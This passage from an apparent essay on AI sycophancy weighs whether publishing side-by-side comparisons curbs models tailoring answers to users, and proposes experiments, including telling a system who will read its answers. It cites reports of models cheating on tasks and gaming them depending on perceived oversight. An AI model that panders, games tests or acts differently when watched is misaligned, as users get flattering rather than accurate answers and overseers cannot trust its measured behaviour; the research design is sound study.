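A more basic limit is that the comparison can't detect a system that panders to everyone in the same way. Suppose a system has a hundred users, and its developer earns a point for each one who hears what they already believe. If fifty think a claim is true and fifty think it is false, tailoring earns 100 points and giving everyone the same answer earns 50. If being caught giving different answers would lose the developer more than 50 points, the developer will prefer a single answer. Agreeing with either group earns the same 50 points, so even a small reward for accuracy is enough to make the developer choose the answer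 that the evidence supports.

If ninety of the hundred believe the claim, giving everyone the popular answer earns 90, and a penalty of just over 10 would stop the tailoring. But if the evidence is against the claim, the true answer earns only 10, so the developer would need a reward for accuracy of more than 80 to choose it. Publishing comparisons should therefore help most on questions that divide users, such as party politics. On questions where nearly everyone shares the same mistake, it may only replace tailoring with the kind of pandering that tempted the official in the camera case.

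### An experiment to settle it

No published study appears to have directly tested whether publication makes AI systems tailor their answers more. The results for Claude Fable 5.2 come closest, but they concern cheating on a task, and the added line said only that someone was measuring the model's behaviour.

Researchers could directly test whether publishing AI behaviour increases tailoring by giving several teams of developers the same model, paying them according to how many users choose their version, and randomly assigning them to three arrangements. In the first, users would see only the answers to their own questions. In the second, they would also see a public ranking based on everyone's votes. In the third, they would also see how each system had answered the same question from someone with the opposite view. The researchers would then measure tailoring on questions the teams had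 never seen, using both new accounts and accounts with a history. They would also need to check accuracy on questions that most users get wrong, because a system that pandered by giving everyone the same popular but wrong answer would show no tailoring.

If the reasoning above is right, the ranking should increase tailoring and the comparisons should reduce it. Accuracy on questions most users get wrong might not improve under any of the arrangements.

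The experiment should also vary what the system is told about its readers. According to the forum post *why do models task game*, whether the AI model DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight and the grader's ability. Researchers could tell a system, at random, that only the user will read its answer, that the answer will be public, or that it will appear next to the answer given to someone who disagrees with the user. Any difference in its answers would be the system's own reaction to its audience, since its training would be the same in each case.

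The publishers of a test like the Pander Score could check the effect of publication by writing a new set of claims, publishing the questions and scores for a random half, and keeping the rest secret. If later models tailored less on both halves, publication would probably have improved their behaviour in general. If they improved only on the published half, developers would have been training for the test.
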